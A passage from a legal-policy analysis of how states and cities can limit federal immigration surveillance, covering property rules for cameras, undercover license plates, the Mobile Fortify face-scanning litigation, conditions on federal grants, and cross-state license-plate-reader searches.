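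Federal judges dismissed both challenges, the Washtenaw case on August 21 and the New Jersey case on September 4. The Washtenaw judge found that immigration law doesn't give officers an unrestricted right to use county property. The New Jersey judge held that the state was acting as a proprietor, not regulating the federal government, and that the order didn't substantially interfere with enforcement because officers could work from other places. The judge also rejected the discrimination claim because only the federal government may enforce immigration law.

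Unlike a mask law, which applies to agents wherever they go in the state, New Jersey's order only denies them the use of state property. An agent who can't park a command vehicle at a state depot can park it somewhere else.

However, the New Jersey decision is hard to reconcile with some of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. The New Jersey judge considered how much the order interfered with federal work, while Bennett said that the amount of interference doesn't matter once a state directly regulates federal agents. The New Jersey ruling gives cities an example of a successful proprietor defense, which was missing in the King County case, but it comes from a single trial judge in another circuit. A California city could still distinguish the King County case because the county had told private companies not to serve ICE on land they leased, whereas New Jersey told federal officers to stay out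 of areas the state itself controlled.

A property rule is also harder to defend when it extends beyond the property. Illinois bars civil arrests at state courthouses and within 1,000 feet of them. That zone can include streets, shops and homes that the state doesn't own, so the state can't defend the whole rule as a decision about its own property. The judge who let the federal challenge to the Bivens Act proceed also let the challenge to this rule proceed. But in November 2025, a judge dismissed the federal suit over New York's law against civil immigration arrests at or near its courthouses. The government appealed.

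Chicago has found its property rules hard to enforce. The city and state's complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), describes an executive order of October 6, 2025, that barred certain immigration enforcement from city parking lots and garages. The city posted signs at two lots for rideshare drivers at O'Hare airport, but the complaint alleges that agents still raided the lots several times and arrested eleven people on October 18. It also alleges that agents used some school parking lots more often after the schools posted signs.

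Chicago and Illinois argued that federal agents must respect a state's property, citing a case that Texas won. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with Texas after Border Patrol agents cut razor wire the state had put up near the Mexican border. The precedent is useful to cities because it came from a conservative court and protected a state that wanted more immigration enforcement.

### Federal cameras on local poles

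The property rulings should apply to a federal plate reader on a city light pole or beside a state highway. If a federal agency needs permission to install the camera, the state or city can probably refuse, because refusing doesn't dictate which cameras agents use. Agents can still install one on federal land, or on private land with the owner's consent.

In February 2026, EFF and allied groups asked California to revoke permits that its transportation department had given the Border Patrol and the Drug Enforcement Administration for hidden plate readers on highways near the Mexican border. Through these permits, the state had been helping federal agencies watch its roads while state law restricted how local police could share plate data.

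The Justice Department is challenging three New Mexico measures in court, arguing that they discriminate against the federal government. Doña Ana County passed a resolution against authorizing permits or contracts for the use of county property in immigration enforcement, and Albuquerque and Bernalillo County have ordinances against using their property for that purpose. A ruling for Doña Ana County would be the closest precedent yet for refusing a camera permit, though its resolution isn't specifically about cameras.

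A city is most exposed to a discrimination claim if it lets the state police put plate readers on its poles but refuses the FBI. Both agencies look for stolen cars and fugitives, so the New Jersey judge's answer wouldn't help the city much. Barring all outside agencies' cameras from city poles would be safer, but the city would lose state police cameras it might want. It could instead allow outside cameras only for criminal investigations. That rule would mainly affect ICE and the Border Patrol, and the city could point out that it applied the same limit to everyone.

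Permits a state has already issued are a little harder to revoke, because the federal agency has relied on them. The state should use any termination clause and give the required notice. If an agency leaves its camera in place, the state should ask a court to order its removal, since a state employee who damaged federal property could face prosecution.

Refusing a permit may not keep federal cameras off a road. Agents can mount plate readers on their own vehicles and drive on public streets like anyone else. If Congress has authorized it, the federal government can also take state or city land by eminent domain, as long as it pays for the land. A permit rule therefore mostly makes fixed surveillance slower and more expensive.

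### Undercover license plates

Federal agents who follow people in unmarked cars often depend on states for ordinary-looking license plates. The federal rules cited in *Illinois v Trump Administration* require a federal vehicle to carry US government plates or comply with the registration laws of the state where it mainly operates. If a state won't issue undercover plates, agents may have to use government plates, which identify them to the people they are watching.

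The table gives the Justice Department's allegations in the four suits it filed over such plates on May 27, 2026, as ILRC summarizes them.

| State | What the state did |
|---|---|
| Maine | Paused plates for federal agencies in January, then offered them if agency heads promised not to use them for civil immigration enforcement |
| Washington | Stopped issuing and renewing plates for DHS agencies but continued to supply other federal agencies |
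| Oregon | Paused plates for federal agencies in April but not for state and local police |
| Massachusetts | Refused plates to ICE and CBP, on the ground that it distinguishes civil investigations from criminal ones |

No court had ruled on these suits by the fall. The states have a plausible defense under the anti-commandeering rule, because they would have to use their own staff and records to help federal agents hide their identities. But they already provide this help to other police agencies, so the discrimination claims are stronger than the ones that failed against New Jersey and Washtenaw.

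Maine probably has the best chance. Its condition for issuing plates depends on how an agency uses them, and in May the state amended its form to allow immigration enforcement that is incidental to a criminal investigation. ICE's criminal investigators could therefore get plates on much the same terms as state detectives.

If the allegations are true, Oregon has the weakest position because it excluded only federal agencies. Washington and Massachusetts are in between. Both can say they are withholding help with immigration enforcement, but a rule that excludes all of ICE also excludes its criminal investigators. Massachusetts would have a more convincing defense if it offered license plates to ICE for criminal cases.

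The cases matter for camera rules because they may show whether a state can supply some federal agencies and refuse others. A city that shares its plate reads with the FBI but not ICE makes the same distinction as Washington.

### Minnesota's Tenth Amendment claim

A state that can't regulate federal agents can ask a court to stop them. On January 12, 2026, Minnesota and Illinois both sued DHS over its enforcement operations (Law360, *State of Illinois et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*).

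In *Minnesota v. Noem*, Minnesota, Minneapolis and St. Paul challenged a surge of federal immigration agents into the Twin Cities. They argued that the surge itself was a form of commandeering, because the federal government was using it to make them give up their sanctuary policies and the disorder forced local police to divert officers from other work.

Judge Katherine Menendez refused to block the operation on January 31. She found no precedent for applying the anti-commandeering rule to a deployment of federal officers. The plaintiffs also hadn't given her a way to tell when lawful enforcement became unlawful pressure on a state. Her ruling was preliminary, but it exposed a serious problem with the anti-commandeering argument. *Printz* and *Murphy* stop Congress from giving orders to states, but here the federal government was sending its own employees to enforce federal law.

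The grand jury subpoenas that the same court quashed in June made direct demands on state and local officials, whereas a deployment can put pressure on a state without demanding anything from it. A judge who treated that pressure as commandeering would have to decide how many agents the federal government could send.

The anti-commandeering argument is even weaker against surveillance that federal agents carry out themselves. When an ICE agent scans a face with a federal phone and compares it with federal records, the agent uses no local officers or databases. The anti-commandeering rule would be relevant only if the agency ordered the state to supply driver's license photos for the search.

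### Illinois's case against Mobile Fortify

Illinois and Chicago also made a Tenth Amendment claim, but their better argument about face scanning was that DHS was breaking federal law. That argument avoids the problem California had, because a court can hold a federal agency to the limits Congress set without applying any state rule.

The suit by Illinois and Chicago challenged several practices from Operation Midway Blitz, the immigration crackdown that began in the Chicago area in September 2025, including roving patrols, warrantless arrests, and the use of tear gas and the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify. A DHS spokesperson called the suit "baseless", according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois, Chicago Sue Over ‘Menacing’ Immigration Tactics*.

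According to the complaint, DHS launched the app around June 2025, and agents had used it in the field more than 100,000 times. DHS keeps the face photos and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of US citizens, and doesn't let people decline a scan. An internal privacy analysis from February 2025 acknowledged that agents don't know a person's citizenship when they first encounter them, and allowed agents to collect information "regardless of citizenship or immigration status."

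The complaint gives examples from Illinois. In October 2025, masked Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Aurora. One, a 16-year-old, said he was a citizen but didn't have his school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the teenager's face. In Chicago, agents allegedly handcuffed a man walking home from the gym, put him in their car, scanned his face, and then acknowledged that he was a citizen, as he had told them.

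Illinois and Chicago relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside federal agency actions that exceed the agency's legal authority or lack a reasoned explanation. They argued that Congress has authorized DHS to collect biometric data only in certain cases, such as at the border, from visa applicants, or from immigrants already in removal proceedings. A pedestrian in Chicago usually doesn't fall into any of these categories.

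They also argued that DHS had changed its policy without explaining why. CBP used its earlier face recognition system at airports and other border crossings. Citizens could decline, and if they agreed, CBP kept their photos only until it had verified their identities. Biometric Update notes that this system went through years of pilot programs and privacy review. In 2023, DHS adopted a directive that required testing for bias and barred agents from using a face match as the only basis for an enforcement action. DHS had rescinded the directive by February 14, 2025.

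The argument about the missing explanation seems stronger than the one about authority. DHS could say that immigration officers have a general power to question people they believe to be noncitizens, and that checking a face tests their answers. DHS would have a harder time justifying keeping a citizen's photo for 15 years after the app had shown that agents had no reason to hold the person. It could still object that using an app in the field isn't a "final" agency action, which the statute requires for court review.

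No court has answered these questions. In *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, the government moved to dismiss on March 16, and Judge Sara Ellis heard argument on September 2, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. She dismissed the case on November 30 because Illinois and Chicago lacked standing. According to the Chicago Sun-Times' account of her opinion, quoted in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), many agents had left Illinois by the time the plaintiffs sued, so only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct" remained.

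Ellis wrote that she "does not condone" what the administration did during the operation, and she gave the plaintiffs until February 1 to file a new complaint. She told them to focus on policies that agents were still enforcing and "in which they have a direct interest." Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) also reports that she thought the suit came too late. A state that wants to challenge a federal surveillance practice should therefore sue while agents are still using it there.

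Illinois may find it harder to show a direct interest. A state generally can't sue the federal government just to protect its residents' rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Haaland v. Brackeen*. The complaint alleges that Mobile Fortify undermines the state constitution's privacy protections and interferes with public programs, but the people whose faces agents scanned have a much more obvious injury. Illinois would have a better claim if it could show that agents scanned state employees at work or used the app during raids on city property such as the O'Hare lots.

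People whom agents have scanned or recorded can sue for themselves. They may struggle to get an order against future scans, because the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) that a man police had choked couldn't get an injunction without showing that they were likely to choke him again. But if DHS keeps a person's face photo for 15 years, that person can ask a court to order its deletion, and the claim doesn't end when the agents leave town.

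Private plaintiffs can also sue under the First Amendment. The *Complaint* (2026) in a federal case filed in Southern California on July 24 alleges that DHS has a secret policy of recording people who peacefully observe its agents. These plaintiffs have to show only that the government is punishing or discouraging their own protected speech, not that a state has lost control over its affairs. A city can support such a case with a brief or evidence from its cameras and police reports, even if it couldn't have brought the case itself.

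## Whether federal funding can be made to depend on cooperation

The anti-commandeering rule stops Congress from ordering a city to give ICE access to its cameras. But Congress can make funding conditional on that access, because the city is free to turn the money down.

The second Trump administration has tried to use federal money this way without waiting for Congress. On Inauguration Day in 2025, the president signed an order calling for an end to all federal funding for sanctuary jurisdictions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New Jersey v. United States Department of Justice*. A month later, DHS told its agencies to stop funding them. Its memorandum defined a sanctuary jurisdiction to include any that failed to honor DHS requests for cooperation, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Under that definition, a police department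 that denied ICE a plate-reader account could lose its homeland security grants.

### The spending tests

The main precedent is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The Supreme Court upheld the condition without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly.

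Under *Dole*, Congress must spend for the general welfare, and courts rarely question its judgment about what qualifies. It must state any condition on the money clearly enough that states know what they are agreeing to. The condition must relate to the purpose of the program, and it can't require a state to do something unconstitutional. The offer can't be so coercive that the state has no real choice.

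The Court first struck down a funding condition as coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to cover more people through Medicaid could lose all their Medicaid funding. Chief Justice John Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head". A state that lost Medicaid funding would lose more than 10% of its budget, while South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% in *Dole*.

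All these tests assume that Congress set the condition or authorized an agency to set it. The table shows how they apply to a city's camera data.

| Test | Likely to pass | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Congress requires sharing in the grant statute | An agency adds the requirement on its own |
| Clarity | The city must give federal police an account on any plate reader the grant buys | The city must "cooperate" with federal officials |
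| Relation to the program | The grant pays for the cameras | The grant pays for buses |
| Coercion | A city that refuses loses the camera grant | A city that refuses loses all its transportation money |

The relation test would probably be the most disputed. If a grant is meant to fight crime, sharing plate reads to find a murder suspect clearly serves its purpose. Sharing them to find someone who overstayed a visa is harder to connect to that purpose, because overstaying is usually a civil matter. But courts have applied this test loosely, and federal lawyers could argue that ICE also arrests people with criminal records.

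### The policing-grant split

The first Trump administration tested these limits with the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, the Justice Department's main grant for state and local policing. Starting in 2017, the department told recipients to certify that they complied with Section 1373, give ICE notice before releasing certain prisoners, and let immigration agents into their jails.

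In 2020, the Second Circuit upheld all three conditions against New York City and seven states. The court found authority for the conditions in the grant statute, which requires applicants to certify that they will follow "all other applicable Federal laws" and that there has been "appropriate coordination with affected agencies". It also found no commandeering, because the states could decline the grant.

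The First, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits ruled against the department in similar cases, though they didn't all consider the same conditions. The Third Circuit read the coordination clause as applying to the programs the grant would fund, not to immigration enforcement in general. This seems the better reading, because if a general promise to coordinate let the department demand help with immigration, the department could demand help with almost anything.

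The Supreme Court never resolved the split because the parties dropped the remaining cases in 2021, after the Biden administration abandoned the conditions. The Second Circuit's ruling therefore remains precedent in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Under that ruling, Section 1373 could bind a city as a term of a grant even if the statute can't override the city's laws.

### San Francisco and the other cities

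Judge William Orrick blocked a similar funding order in 2017, in a case brought by San Francisco and Santa Clara County. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2018 that the executive branch couldn't withhold the grants "without congressional authorization" (CalMatters, 2018). When the cities challenged Trump's new orders in 2025, Orrick blocked the funding freeze, according to Roll Call's *Federal judge blocks US funding freeze for sanctuary jurisdictions*.

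In April 2025, Judge Orrick issued a preliminary injunction for San Francisco, Santa Clara and 14 other cities and counties. Trump signed another order four days later, and the judge ruled that the government couldn't use it to get around the injunction. In August, Orrick extended the protection to Boston, Chicago, Denver, Los Angeles and 30 other places, according to KQED's *Judge Blocks Trump From Cutting Money to SF, Santa Clara County*.

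The Ninth Circuit heard the government's appeal in December 2025. Trump-appointed judges asked whether his new orders required agencies to cut funding, as the 2017 order had. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit appears ready to lift block on Trump sanctuary-city funding order* described a reversal of Judge Orrick's decision as likely. ILRC still listed the appeal as undecided in September 2026, so the injunctions remained in force.

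A reversal on that ground would mean that the cities had to wait and challenge the specific grant terms agencies wrote under the orders, not that a president may defund sanctuary cities.

In 2025, the federal housing and transportation departments added conditions to grants they had already awarded. The transportation department required recipients to cooperate with ICE and not impede it. The housing department barred spending that by "design or effect" helped policies meant to shield people from deportation. San Francisco alone had about $240 million in housing grants and $2 billion in transportation grants subject to the new terms, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties*.

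On August 25, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of a preliminary injunction for 31 local governments in *County of King v. Turner*. Judge Margaret McKeown reasoned that the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress, so each condition needed a basis in a statute. The housing department relied on a clause that let it set terms for running a homelessness program in "an effective and efficient manner". McKeown held that the clause covered terms that helped the program work, not terms that served the president's views on other subjects. Judge Patrick Bumatay would have upheld the department's immigration conditions as a proper use of executive authority.

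The government didn't appeal the part of the injunction that blocked the ICE-cooperation condition, the condition closest to a demand for camera access. The ruling therefore doesn't decide that condition directly, but McKeown's reasoning would apply to it, and her opinion binds federal trial judges across the western states.

### Transportation, disaster and policing money

States brought their own cases, mostly in the federal trial court in Rhode Island. *California v. Department of Transportation* began after the transportation secretary told all grant recipients in April 2025 that they had to cooperate with immigration enforcement. The department argued that it was only reminding them to obey federal law, according to California Insider's *Judge Rules Trump Admin Illegally Tied Transportation Grants to Immigration Enforcement*. This defense is weak because no federal law requires states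 to help ICE.

On November 4, 2025, Judge John McConnell permanently blocked the condition for the states that had sued. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, he found that it exceeded the department's authority, lacked a reasoned explanation and violated the Spending Clause. The government appealed on January 2, 2026, and dropped it 11 days later.

In September 2025, the court in *Illinois v. FEMA* permanently blocked immigration conditions on grants from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of DHS. It called the pressure on the states "economic dragooning", a phrase from *NFIB* that the State of Illinois et al.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes. DHS then put the same terms into the states' award letters, with a clause under which they would take effect if a court lifted the injunction. In October, the court ordered DHS to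 remove them.

DHS also cut states' money without setting a condition. Judge Mary McElroy ruled in December 2025 that it had illegally reduced counterterrorism grants to New York, 11 other states and the District of Columbia because they wouldn't support its immigration policy, Newsday reported. An agency that can't legally demand access to a city's cameras might similarly punish the city for refusing by cutting its next grant. A court can stop that too, but the city has to show that it lost the money because it refused.

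The government dropped its appeal in the FEMA case on September 1, 2026. By then, the states had filed a new suit over DHS's 2026 grant terms. They said the immigration conditions were essentially the same as those the court had already blocked, and that DHS had added demands about how states run elections. The states had been allocated more than $740 million from the Homeland Security Grant Program that year, and at least $148 million depended on the election terms. On November 9, the court enforced its earlier judgment against the new immigration conditions, according to *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration's Latest Attempt* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

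The ruling most relevant to police cameras came five days earlier. In July 2025, the Justice Department placed immigration conditions on grants for crime victims. After states sued, the department removed them from more than $1.3 billion in funding, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown and Coalition Win Major Case*. In 2026 it attached similar conditions to other grants, including Byrne grants. *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the terms required access to people in custody, notice before their release, and compliance with rules on immigration-related information.

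On November 4, 2026, McConnell permanently blocked these conditions for more than 20 states. New York, one of the states that sued, would have faced the Second Circuit's 2020 precedent in its own federal courts. But the case was in Rhode Island, which is in the First Circuit, and the First Circuit had ruled the other way.

These victories protect only the parties that sued, and because the government dropped its appeals over the transportation and FEMA conditions, the First Circuit never wrote an opinion that would bind other judges. DHS has already rewritten a blocked condition and tried again. In August 2025, the Supreme Court also suggested that some disputes over canceled grants belong instead in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. A city is therefore probably safer challenging a condition before it signs the grant agreement than suing after an agency has canceled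 the grant.

### If Congress wrote the condition

Most of these judges could decide the cases by reading the grant statutes. If Congress hadn't authorized a condition, the agency lost, and the judge didn't need to decide which conditions Congress itself could impose. Some judges also found violations of the Spending Clause.

The same reasoning applies to subjects other than immigration. In September 2026, Judge Amir Ali ruled for cities and counties in Ohio, Texas and Tennessee that objected to the election terms in their homeland security grants. He wrote that Congress hadn't authorized such demands, "whether sound or not as a matter of policy" (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Trump can't hold terror funds 'hostage' to coerce election reforms*).

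If Congress itself passed a sharing condition, cities would lose their best argument. They also couldn't argue that the agency had failed to explain its decision, because Congress doesn't have to give reasons. *Murphy*'s private-actor test wouldn't help them either, since a grant condition binds recipients because they agree to it and doesn't need to displace state law.

In 2006, Congress passed a law that cuts a state's Byrne grant by 10% if its sex-offender registry doesn't meet federal standards, including standards for sharing the data. Congress could similarly require every police department that buys plate readers with Byrne money to give federal agencies access to them.

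That condition would probably be constitutional because it could be written clearly, it would concern the equipment the grant had paid for, and the amounts are small. Knapp puts New Jersey's Byrne allocation for 2025 at about $4.2 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of the state's budget. New Jersey could refuse that money much more easily than it could give up Medicaid.

A broader condition would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If Congress threatened to withhold all of a state's highway funding unless its cities gave ICE access to every camera, the states could argue that the condition had little to do with roads and left them no real choice. They would have a strong case under *NFIB*, though the Court didn't say exactly how much pressure is too much. A city could also object that it had no fair notice of a condition added after it accepted the money.

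At the start of 2025, the House adopted rules that set up a possible vote on a bill to cut off funding for sanctuary cities. The bill targeted money a city intended to use to benefit undocumented immigrants, so it wasn't a data-sharing condition. The House hadn't voted on it by late April 2025, according to Roll Call.

### Grants that pay for cameras

Federal grants already help police buy surveillance equipment. Byrne grants can pay for police technology, and the state portion of the Homeland Security Grant Program can pay for equipment upgrades that serve the program's counterterrorism purpose. In their July 2026 complaint, Illinois and other plaintiffs point out that the statute authorizing the homeland security grants doesn't list civil immigration enforcement as a permitted use. Buying a camera with one of these grants therefore doesn't automatically require a city to give ICE an account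 to access it.

The Justice Department has commonly required information systems bought with its grants to follow shared technical standards, so that different agencies' databases can exchange records. This requirement makes it possible to connect a city's database to another agency's, but it doesn't oblige the city to approve the connection.

Operation Stonegarden, another part of the Homeland Security Grant Program, involves much closer cooperation. It pays for overtime and equipment, which has included plate readers, for police near the borders and coasts. The local agencies plan their operations with the Border Patrol. A department that accepts this money for a joint operation will find it hard to argue that the Border Patrol shouldn't see the results. A local government can still decline the grant, as Pima County, Arizona, did in 2018.

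A city should read the award document as carefully as its vendor contract, especially if the award includes a general promise to cooperate with federal officials. In its ruling on the housing and transportation grants, the Ninth Circuit explained that a recipient that falsely certifies meeting an important condition can be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. A city that signs such a promise while keeping ICE out of its cameras could face a claim for more than the grant was worth. If the city can't get the term removed or blocked, it would be safer paying for the cameras itself.

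## Agencies of other states, and a city's own state

Police in other states search many of the same cameras as ICE, but they can't invoke the Supremacy Clause. Texas law doesn't override Illinois law, so Illinois has more freedom to keep out a Texas sheriff than to keep out a federal agency. A city has much less freedom to restrict its own state, which can usually rewrite the city's rules.

### The Texas abortion search

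On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network twice for a woman's car. He gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." Logs that EFF obtained show that the first search covered the previous week on 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a full month on 83,345. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* revealed the larger search later that month and noted that it included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

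Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock Safety repeated his account, saying she was a missing person and "never under criminal investigation", and called the reporting "purposefully misleading".

The records EFF later obtained contradict much of this. The woman's partner had reported her abortion to the sheriff's office about two weeks afterward. Deputies opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", collected his photographs and the envelope the pills had come in, and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Prosecutors said Texas law didn't allow it. The lead detective mentioned neither blood nor a worried family in a sworn account of the case. The woman came to the sheriff's office a week later to report that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head.

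The sergeant wrote his report on June 5, after the story became national news. He said that officers at the scene had told him about a large amount of blood, and that he worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. He may well have been worried, and the partner later faced charges over the assault. But the sergeant didn't explain why he had typed the abortion as his reason, and the case number he entered belonged to the death investigation.

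For other states, his motive matters less than the fact that he didn't need anyone's permission. Kate Bertash of the Digital Defense Fund, who studies license plate readers and abortion surveillance, told 404 Media that Flock had given police "extraterritorial reach into other states".

RANGE Media's *‘Had an abortion, search for female.’* reports that the Texas search included the sheriff's cameras in Spokane County, Washington, although the state bars its police from helping out-of-state agencies prosecute people for abortions that are legal there. The search ran automatically because the county had joined National Lookup, so no Spokane deputy had to help. Outside agencies ran most of the about 2.3 million searches of the county's cameras in the first half of 2025, while the sheriff's office and two other local police departments ran less than 5%. The sheriff has since left National Lookup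 and now shares only with agencies in Washington and a few in Idaho.

### What one state owes another

The Constitution doesn't require a state to open its databases to another state's police. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously let Virginia limit its public-records law to its own citizens. If Virginia can deny public records to a Rhode Island resident, it can surely deny confidential records to a Rhode Island police department.

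Two kinds of demand from another state have constitutional force. One is a final court judgment, which a state must generally honor under the Full Faith and Credit Clause, even if the judgment rests on a law contrary to its own policy. If a Texas court orders someone to pay damages and that person moves to Illinois, Illinois courts normally have to enforce the order. The clause also mentions other states' laws, but courts apply it much more loosely to those, and Illinois police don't have to enforce Texas's abortion ban.

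A state must also hand over a person who is charged with a crime in another state and has fled from there. The Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987) that federal courts can order a governor to comply. But this duty covers only fugitives. In 2025, New York's governor refused to send Louisiana a doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. The doctor had worked from New York, so she hadn't fled Louisiana.

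A police department can ignore another state's ordinary request to search its license plate database, because the request is neither a judgment nor an extradition demand. Even a search warrant from a Texas judge has no force of its own in Illinois, so Texas police who want an Illinois department's records need either the department's consent or an Illinois court's help.

They may have more success with the vendor, because Flock does business in Texas and a Texas court could order it to produce records it stores for an Illinois city. Connecticut has tried to prevent this. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-14* (2026) requires new and renewed plate-reader contracts to forbid the vendor to give outsiders access unless a Connecticut or federal judge has ordered it, and a subpoena or grand jury demand isn't enough. That clause would probably fail against ICE for the same reason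 as Delaware's confidentiality laws. It's stronger against Texas, which can't preempt Connecticut law, though Flock could still face a Texas order that conflicts with its Connecticut contract.

### Written promises and named neighbors

Connecticut's Senate Bill 397 is the strictest of three state laws that deal directly with out-of-state searches. Illinois's 2023 law, *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, is the older model and relies on written promises. New Mexico's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act* (Senate Bill 40) also relies on written promises but adds penalties.

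| | Illinois | New Mexico | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rules in force | January 2024 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Which other states' police can get data | Any that sign a declaration | Any that sign a declaration | New York, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, if they sign a declaration; others need a judicial warrant or a possible match on the federal terrorist watchlist |
| Uses the declaration rules out | Investigating people over immigration status, abortion or other lawful health care | Immigration enforcement, abortion or gender-affirming care cases, and cases based only on protected speech or protest | Immigration enforcement, and cases over abortion or gender-affirming care that is legal in Connecticut |
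| Main penalty | None in the section itself | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, for an intentional violation | Court orders against agencies, and fines of up to $2,500 per violation for vendors |

The Illinois law depends on other states' police honoring the declaration they sign. Flock says it built the declaration into its software in January 2024. However, *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025) reports that Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, had set up its system so that outside agencies could search without signing one. Some agencies that did sign ignored the declaration, and Flock cut off 47 of them after an audit (Flock Safety, 2025).

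The wording of Illinois's law also leaves a gap for federal agencies. It bars sharing license plate data with any "state or local jurisdiction" for the forbidden purposes, and its definition of a law enforcement agency doesn't mention federal ones. A city that wants to keep its plate data from ICE therefore has to rely on Illinois's other sanctuary laws.

New Mexico bars a camera owner from sharing plate reads with anyone if the owner reasonably believes that someone may use them for immigration enforcement. The ban also covers anyone who "has access to" the data, so a Texas department that passed New Mexico plate reads to ICE would be breaking New Mexico law, at least on paper. Each police agency must report every year which out-of-state agencies searched its data, and the state must publish the combined figures. Reporters in Illinois and Washington had to get similar information through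 records requests.

Connecticut barred police from sharing license plate reader data for immigration enforcement after a newspaper found that out-of-state police had searched local cameras thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". Napack reports in *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement* that some Republican lawmakers feared the new rules would make it harder to catch criminals who cross state lines.

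That concern is reasonable, but the law leaves police several ways to catch them. Connecticut officers can still compare passing plates with national lists of stolen cars and wanted people, and can search for anyone with an outstanding warrant, including a Texas warrant. A Texas detective who has a suspect but not yet enough evidence for a warrant would lose a lead. Nearby crimes are probably the most common cross-border cases, and for those the three neighboring states can still get data without a warrant.

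The neighbors' declarations are still only promises. But *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that a Connecticut department that suspects an outside agency of misusing data must tell the state's police standards council. If the council agrees, it must direct every police agency in Connecticut to stop sharing with that agency. This is a better sanction than a fine because Connecticut can impose it without collecting anything from another state.

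Connecticut's neighbor list is easier to defend against a challenge from Texas than against one from the federal government. The state can favor New York's police over Texas's. But the FBI could object that New York detectives get plate data by signing a form, while federal agents investigating the same crime need a warrant. Connecticut could reply that it treats the FBI the same as police in 46 other states, which is a fairly good answer to a claim that it singled out federal agencies.

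The Justice Department hasn't made this argument. It sued over Senate Bill 397 in May 2026, but its announcement covers only the act's rules on masks, identification and use of force by federal officers. Judge Vernon Oliver heard argument on September 3 and hadn't ruled a week later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Connecticut* (2026). Even if the department wins everything it has asked for, the plate-reader rules will remain in force.

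### Reaching an officer in another state

A state can discipline its own police in many ways, but none of them would have affected the sergeant in Johnson County. Connecticut, for example, can suspend or revoke the certification of an officer who maliciously misuses plate data, and residents can ask a court to stop a department from breaking the sharing rules.

The main obstacle to suing another state is *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019). The inventor Gilbert Hyatt said he had moved from California to Nevada shortly before he earned millions from a computer patent. California's tax agency thought he had faked the date of the move and investigated him in Nevada. He sued the agency in a Nevada court for invading his privacy, among other things. A jury awarded him nearly $500 million, which later rulings cut to $100,000. The Supreme Court then threw out the case, five to four, holding that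 a private person can't sue a state in another state's courts unless the state being sued consents.

Under *Hyatt*, if Texas state troopers misused Illinois plate data, an Illinois driver couldn't sue their agency in an Illinois court unless Texas agreed. Counties and cities generally don't share their state's immunity, so *Hyatt* might not protect the Johnson County sheriff's office. But an Illinois court would also need jurisdiction over the office, whose only connection with Illinois may be one search that covered thousands of agencies across the country. A driver who won would then have to collect the money in Texas.

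A criminal charge would be even less useful. Illinois would have to ask Texas to hand over the officer, and Texas could refuse because the officer was never in Illinois and so hadn't fled from it. The same limit on extradition protected the doctor in New York.

Illinois could sue Texas directly in the Supreme Court, which hears disputes between states. But the Court takes few of these cases, and they often last for years. A state that discovers misuse can cut off the other agency's access much faster than it can resolve a lawsuit.

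The Fourth Amendment may give drivers some protection regardless of where the officer works. A federal judge in Oklahoma found that an officer violated it by searching a nationwide plate-reader database without a warrant (Gougherty, 2026, *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*). If higher courts agreed, a driver could sue the officer in the officer's own state, and *Hyatt* wouldn't matter. But other judges have rejected similar claims, so drivers can't rely much on the ruling for now.

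### When the state requires cooperation

The anti-commandeering rule restrains only the federal government, so a state legislature can usually order its cities to help ICE.

Texas did this in 2017 with a law, SB 4, that requires local jails to honor ICE detainers. Under the law, cities also can't stop their officers from asking about immigration status or giving federal immigration officers reasonable or necessary help. Officials who break it can face large daily fines and removal from office. El Cenizo, a small city on the Mexican border, sued along with San Antonio, Austin, Houston, Dallas and others.

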